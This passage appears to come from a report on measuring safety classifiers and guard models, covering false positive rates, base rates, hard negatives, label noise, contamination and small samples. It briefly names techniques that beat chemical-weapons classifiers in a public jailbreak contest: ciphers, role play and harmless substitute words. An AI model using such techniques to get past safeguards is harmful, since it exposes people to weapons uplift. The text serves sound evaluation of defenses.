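The order of the other models changed too. GLM-5.3-Flash had the second-highest F1 on responses but caught only 48.3% of harmful responses at the 5% limit. Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, caught 65.7%, and Iris Content Guard caught 93.2%. Ovalle and colleagues blame the clustering of the reasoning models' scores near 0 or 1, the same problem that *Reasoning's Razor* found.

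The developers used their own benchmark and policy for this comparison, which probably favours their model. On public datasets, after they removed items whose labels conflicted with that policy, the best reasoning model had a slightly higher average F1 at default settings. The comparison still shows that a tie on F1 is a poor guide to performance under a strict limit.

A tester who has scores for only one of the products can move that product's threshold until its false positive rate matches the rate published for the other. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for attacks on language models, uses this method separately for each dataset. It notes that choosing the threshold on the same items used for the final score makes the adjustable product look slightly better than it is. Choosing the threshold on separate data avoids this.

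*BioFirewall* (2026) applies the same idea to biosecurity screening by comparing a classifier for biological sequences with Claude models at each Claude model's false positive rate. Under one way of interpreting its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 1.5% of safe records and 28.1% of hazardous ones. At the same false positive rate, the classifier flagged 92.1% of the hazardous records.

Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate reveals more when that rate is low. At a rate of 37.6%, the classifier caught 99.8% of hazardous records, but almost any good classifier would do well at a rate that high. Low rates need more data, however. The test had only 362 safe records, so about four of them determine the threshold for a 1% rate.

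If neither product returns a score, the tester can still compare them by calculating what would happen if an operator ignored a random share of one product's flags. This would lower the product's sensitivity and false positive rate by the same proportion, and the calculation doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, ignoring 39% of ShieldGemma's flags would reduce its false positive rate from 11.9% to 7.2%, matching GPT-OSS Safeguard's. Its sensitivity would fall from 45.5% to 27.5%, still above GPT-OSS Safeguard's 24.9%. ShieldGemma therefore did better on this benchmark, although neither model was better on both measures at its original setting.

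A comparison of classifiers at one false positive rate applies only near that rate, because their ROC curves can cross. A buyer who knows the highest false positive rate they can accept should compare products at that rate. A tester who publishes results for many buyers should report recall at several false positive rates, or the whole ROC curve over the range that people might use, along with the number of safe items used to set each threshold.

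## How test sets change the measured error rates

Even when a tester sets two classifiers to the same false positive rate, the results depend on which items are in the test and how they were labelled. These choices alone can change a classifier's measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points or more.

### The share of harmful items

The table gives the F1 scores of two invented classifiers on test sets with different shares of harmful items. The lenient classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, and the strict one has 75% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate.

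| Share of items that are harmful | F1, lenient | F1, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 7% | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The lenient classifier performs better than the strict one on the balanced test but worse on the other two, even though it separates harmful from safe items better. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, it would detect about 81% of harmful items at the strict classifier's false positive rate of 2%.

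Artificial Analysis ranks guard models by their average F1 on three datasets. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. The lenient classifier would score 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest even if its false positive and false negative rates were the same on both. A lower F1 on ToxicChat therefore isn't evidence that real users' prompts are harder to classify. Weighting the three datasets equally keeps ToxicChat's 5,083 prompts from dominating the average, but the F1 on each dataset still depends on its share of unsafe prompts.

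Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 65% of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 was right 59.9% of the time with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, which Young presents as a case of larger models doing worse.

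| Llama Guard 3 | Sensitivity | False positive rate | d′ | Accuracy, 65% harmful | Accuracy if 7% were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57.6% | 35.9% | 0.55 | 59.9% | 64% |
| 8 billion | 21.8% | 2.7% | 1.15 | 48.4% | 92% |

The larger model rarely flags anything, which lowers its accuracy on a test with many harmful prompts. If both models' error rates stayed the same, the larger model would be more accurate on any test with less than 48% harmful prompts. Young found a similar reversal for ShieldGemma, but the mix of prompts doesn't fully explain it, because the smaller model also has a higher d′ (1.45 against 1.28).

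### Harmless items that look harmful

The false positive rate depends on which safe items a test contains. The chemical-weapons classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary conversations but flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. If a tester replaced a tenth of the ordinary conversations with such questions, the measured rate would rise from about 0.4% to 3%.

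Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench consist largely of hard negatives, which are safe items that resemble harmful ones. They are useful for finding weaknesses, but their error rates are a poor measure of how often ordinary users will be refused.

Hard negatives also lower recall at a fixed false positive rate, because they force the tester to raise the threshold. Suppose ordinary safe items score 0 on average, harmless look-alikes score 2 and harmful items score 3, all with a standard deviation of 1. The same classifier then gives these results:

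| Share of safe items that are look-alikes | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 75% |
| 5% | 0.97 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.87 | 15% |

Adding to a test set a few safe items that resemble harmful ones barely changes AUROC but lowers the classifier's recall at 1% false positives by almost a third. Published figures for this measure are therefore comparable only if the safe items are of the same kind. When setting their thresholds, Sharma and colleagues allowed an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations, but up to 5 points on OR-Bench.

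Even two sets of everyday conversations can give different rates. The older design and the exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues refused the same share of WildChat conversations, but the older design refused almost twice as large a share of live traffic. The live figures come from different weeks and different main models, which may explain some of the gap.

### The mix of harmful items

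Sensitivity likewise depends on which harmful items a tester collects. In the benchmark of 14 guard models by Harsh and colleagues, 73% of the unsafe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, and 27% from BeaverTails. The other two sources, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, supply only 257 of the 43,393 unsafe texts. The last two columns below show recall on all the texts combined and the unweighted average of recall on the four sources.

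| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | All texts | Average of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 80.1% | 94.8% | 54.5% | 100% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| Nemotron Safety | 73.0% | 88.3% | 100% | 99.0% | 77.3% | 90.1% |
| WildGuard | 66.6% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 24.9% | 55.1% |

If each source counted equally, Qwen Guard would fall from first place to sixth, Nemotron Safety would lead, and GPT-OSS Safeguard's recall would more than double. Equal weighting isn't more correct, because it counts 154 StrongREJECT prompts as much as 31,583 texts from the largest source. But GPT-OSS Safeguard misses three quarters of unsafe texts overall while catching four fifths of direct requests for harmful help, and an operator who screens chatbot requests would care more about its recall on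 those requests.

All 35,938 safe texts in this benchmark come from RealToxicityPrompts, so a text's source can reveal its label. A program that flagged every text from the other three sources, without assessing harm, would catch 27% of the unsafe texts with no false positives. Its sensitivity and specificity would both be higher than GPT-OSS Safeguard's.

### Labels from another classifier

The RealToxicityPrompts labels come from Perspective, an automated service that scores text for toxicity. Each item in the dataset is a prompt with a continuation. Harsh and colleagues averaged the scores of the two parts for each of seven kinds of toxicity and labelled the item unsafe if the highest average exceeded 0.5. The guard models, however, received only the prompt. If a prompt scores 0.2 and its continuation 0.9, the average is 0.55, so letting the mild prompt through counts as a miss. If the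 prompt scores 0.7 and the continuation 0.2, the average is 0.45, so flagging the prompt counts as a false positive.

The researchers also tried other cut-offs for the labels. The false positive rates here follow from their figures for recall and precision.

| Perspective cut-off | Texts labelled unsafe | Qwen Guard's recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.2% | 25% | 0.82 |
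| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 46% | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 92.3% | 58% | 0.49 |

Qwen Guard flagged the same 53,000 or so texts in every row. As the cut-off rises, borderline texts move from the unsafe group to the safe one. Recall goes up because the remaining unsafe texts are more blatant, and false positives go up because the safe group gains fairly toxic texts. Neither the model nor its threshold changed, but the result looks just like a lowered threshold, with d′ staying between 1.1 and 1.2. Two studies that label the same texts with different strictness could therefore produce an apparent trade-off between the two errors.

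Harsh and colleagues justify their cut-off of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own results F1 is higher at 0.4 for each of the five models with the highest recall. F1 would be a poor guide even if it did peak at 0.5, because changing the cut-off also changes the share of texts that count as unsafe. They also describe the ranking of models as stable, which is true of the top places, but PoliteGuard, a detector of impolite language, drops from fourth at a cut-off of 0.3 to tenth at 0.7.

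### How the tester asks for a verdict

Guard models are language models, so the instructions around an item can affect the verdict. Young ran five of the guard models with seven prompt templates each. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while the smaller ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A tester who tried only one template could report 48.6% or 69.3% for the same ShieldGemma model on the same prompts.

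Some outputs contain no verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of cases, and one of IBM's Granite Guardian models did so in 11.1%. One such answer was a complete fake news article about coffee. The tester has to decide how to count these outputs. Suppose a model flags 45 of 100 harmful prompts, allows 35 and gives no readable verdict on 20. Its sensitivity is 45% if the tester counts unreadable outputs as misses and 56% if the tester drops them. Harsh and colleagues dropped outputs that they classed as errors. An operator can't drop them, because the system has to block or allow every request.

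### Familiar test items

A developer may have trained a model on the same prompts that a tester later uses, or on similar ones. To check for this, Young compared models' accuracy on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard, which had the highest overall accuracy, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

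The new set also has a larger share of harmful prompts, about 93% compared with 62% in the public set. A model that allows nearly everything will therefore be less accurate on the new set even if its sensitivity stays the same. The last two columns of this table give sensitivities estimated from Young's results, assuming that each model flagged the 10 new safe prompts at the same rate as safe prompts in general. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates for the new prompts could be off by up to seven percentage points.

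| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Sensitivity, public | Sensitivity, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

For Llama Guard, nearly all of the 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the change in the test set's mix of examples. For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the drop in sensitivity is far too large to be due to chance.

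Familiarity is one possible cause, though Young acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Public prompts often ask for something plainly harmful, such as a script to hijack a computer, while many of the new ones are disguised as academic research or corporate security testing. Two annotators agreed closely on the new prompts' labels, but some are debatable. One prompt asks for a late refund because the user's grandmother has died, and another asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Many operators would want their classifier to allow both.

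To isolate the effect of familiarity, a tester would have to write new prompts of the same kinds and difficulty as the public ones. If a model did worse on the new prompts, it would most likely be because it had learned the old ones.

### Fixed attacks and people who adapt

Each fixed set of attacks has its own difficulty. Sharma and colleagues tested one system on attacks recorded during a contest and another on attacks they generated automatically. They had removed generated prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, so most of the remaining prompts worked.

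| Attack set | Attacks that succeed without classifiers | With classifiers | Share of working attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the contest | 14% | 0.5% | 96% |
| Generated automatically | 86% | 4.4% | 95% |

The two systems' attack success rates with classifiers differ by a factor of nine, but both systems stopped almost the same share of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A low success rate means little without the rate for the unprotected model. In the contest data, even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues suggest that attackers trying to get past the safeguards had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

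A fixed test set can't adapt to failed attempts as human attackers do. In Anthropic's week-long public test in 2025, which drew more than 300,000 exchanges, all four successes came in the last two days, so a five-day test would have recorded no successes. The successful attackers used ciphers, role play and harmless words in place of chemical names, all known techniques.

The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have patched them after the first success.

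In their later contests, Cunningham and colleagues measured successes per attempt, which meant they also had to choose which attempts to count. For the last two systems, they stopped charging attempts against participants' credits. Free attempts may encourage people to send more careless ones, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per attempt even if the classifier were no better. To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, the researchers counted only attempts by people for whom the classifier had refused more than 5% of queries. That rule is sensible, but it makes the denominator depend partly on the classifier under test.

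### Choosing a design on the test set

When a developer tries several designs on one test and reports the best result, part of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose ten classifiers each have a true sensitivity of 50%, and their chance errors are independent. On average, the best of the ten will appear to catch about 56% of harmful prompts if the test has 145 of them, and about 51% if it has 7,000.

Cunningham and colleagues used their test set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges to choose the weights for combining classifiers. They also used this kind of data to compare training methods, numbers of layers and lengths of the averaging window. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. If ten designs each had a true miss rate of 1.4% and were tested on 7,000 independent attacks, the best result would be a measured rate of about 1.2%. Choosing the weights probably causes a smaller bias, because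 similar weights give nearly the same verdicts.

The 7,000 exchanges are not independent, so a weight that happens to work well against a few prolific attackers can look better than it is. The researchers could have avoided this by choosing the weights on one group of attackers and reporting results for another. The later contest for the final system avoids this problem because participants produced new attacks after the design was complete.

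Thresholds raise the same issue, because Sharma and colleagues chose theirs on their jailbreak dataset. They had only two numbers to choose and thousands of attacks, so luck could have affected the results only slightly, but the risk grows with each additional setting chosen this way.

### How many items a claim needs

Sharma and colleagues reported an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations, or 19 more refusals. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 11 to 30 such cases, or 0.23% to 0.59%. Anthropic's announcement describes the increase as not statistically significant, which means the sample was too small to rule out ordinary variation in refusals. It does not show that the classifiers caused none. If both systems handled the same conversations, comparing them one conversation at a time would give a more sensitive test.

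A test without any false positives can also prove less than it seems to. If the true false positive rate is r, the chance of seeing no flags among n independent safe items is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a classifier flags none of n safe items, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3 ÷ n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 safe items with no flags. With 5,000 items, a classifier whose true rate is exactly 0.05% would still flag none of them 8% of the time.

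XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so if a classifier flags none of them, that shows only that its false positive rate on similar prompts is probably below 1.2%. The guard model LR-Guard flagged 10 of the 250 (4.0%), so its true rate on similar prompts could be from about 2% to 7%.

Comparing two low rates takes many more items. A tester would need about 180,000 safe conversations for each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false positive rates of 0.073% and 0.050%. A large company can get that many from live traffic, but the public test sets mentioned here are all far smaller.

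Recall is also less reliable when it is measured on a small number of harmful items. The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues has 43,393 unsafe texts, but only 173 are about suicide and self-harm. MD-Judge has the highest recall in that category at 99.4%, ahead of Qwen Guard at 97.7%, a difference of three texts.

### Where the comparison starts

Anthropic announced that its newest Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries, "an 87% drop" from the original system. The drop is from the 0.38% in the earlier study, which measured the increase in refusals when chemical-weapons classifiers protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 0.05% is the share of all queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the newest classifiers, which also cover biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, flagged during a month of traffic.

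Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with the broader rules and measured its refusals on live traffic too. Their results allow several other comparisons with the final system's 0.050%:

| Starting point | Refusal rate | Change to the final system |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, 5,000 conversations | 0.38% | down 87% |
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | down 32% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | up 32% |
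| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% | up 39% |

The rebuilt version is the better baseline for judging the new design because it enforces rules of the same scope and its refusal rate comes from live traffic. Compared with that baseline, refusals fell by about a third. The comparison is still imperfect because the systems ran in different weeks and protected different models, which people may have used for different things.

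Relative changes also don't show how strict the old system was. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards for Fable 5 were stricter than ideal, and the 85% drop in biology-related switches it later reported is measured from that level. An 85% drop could take a false positive rate from 40% to 6% or from 2% to 0.3%, and a user would experience these very differently.

### What a report of better detection has to include

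A reader needs results for the old and new classifiers on the same items, labeled by the same rules, to credit a gain to better detection. The developer should set the thresholds on separate data and report each classifier's sensitivity at the same false positive rate. The reader also needs to know how many harmful and safe items the test set contains, where each group came from, and whether either classifier was trained on these or similar items. The developer should report results for everyday traffic and hard negatives separately, because a single average depends on the proportion of each.

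Cunningham and colleagues' test of adding a probe to an external classifier comes close to this standard, because it compared every system on the same attacks and at the same refusal rate on WildChat. Its main weaknesses are the choice of weights for the test attacks and the lack of a separate limit for harmless scientific requests.
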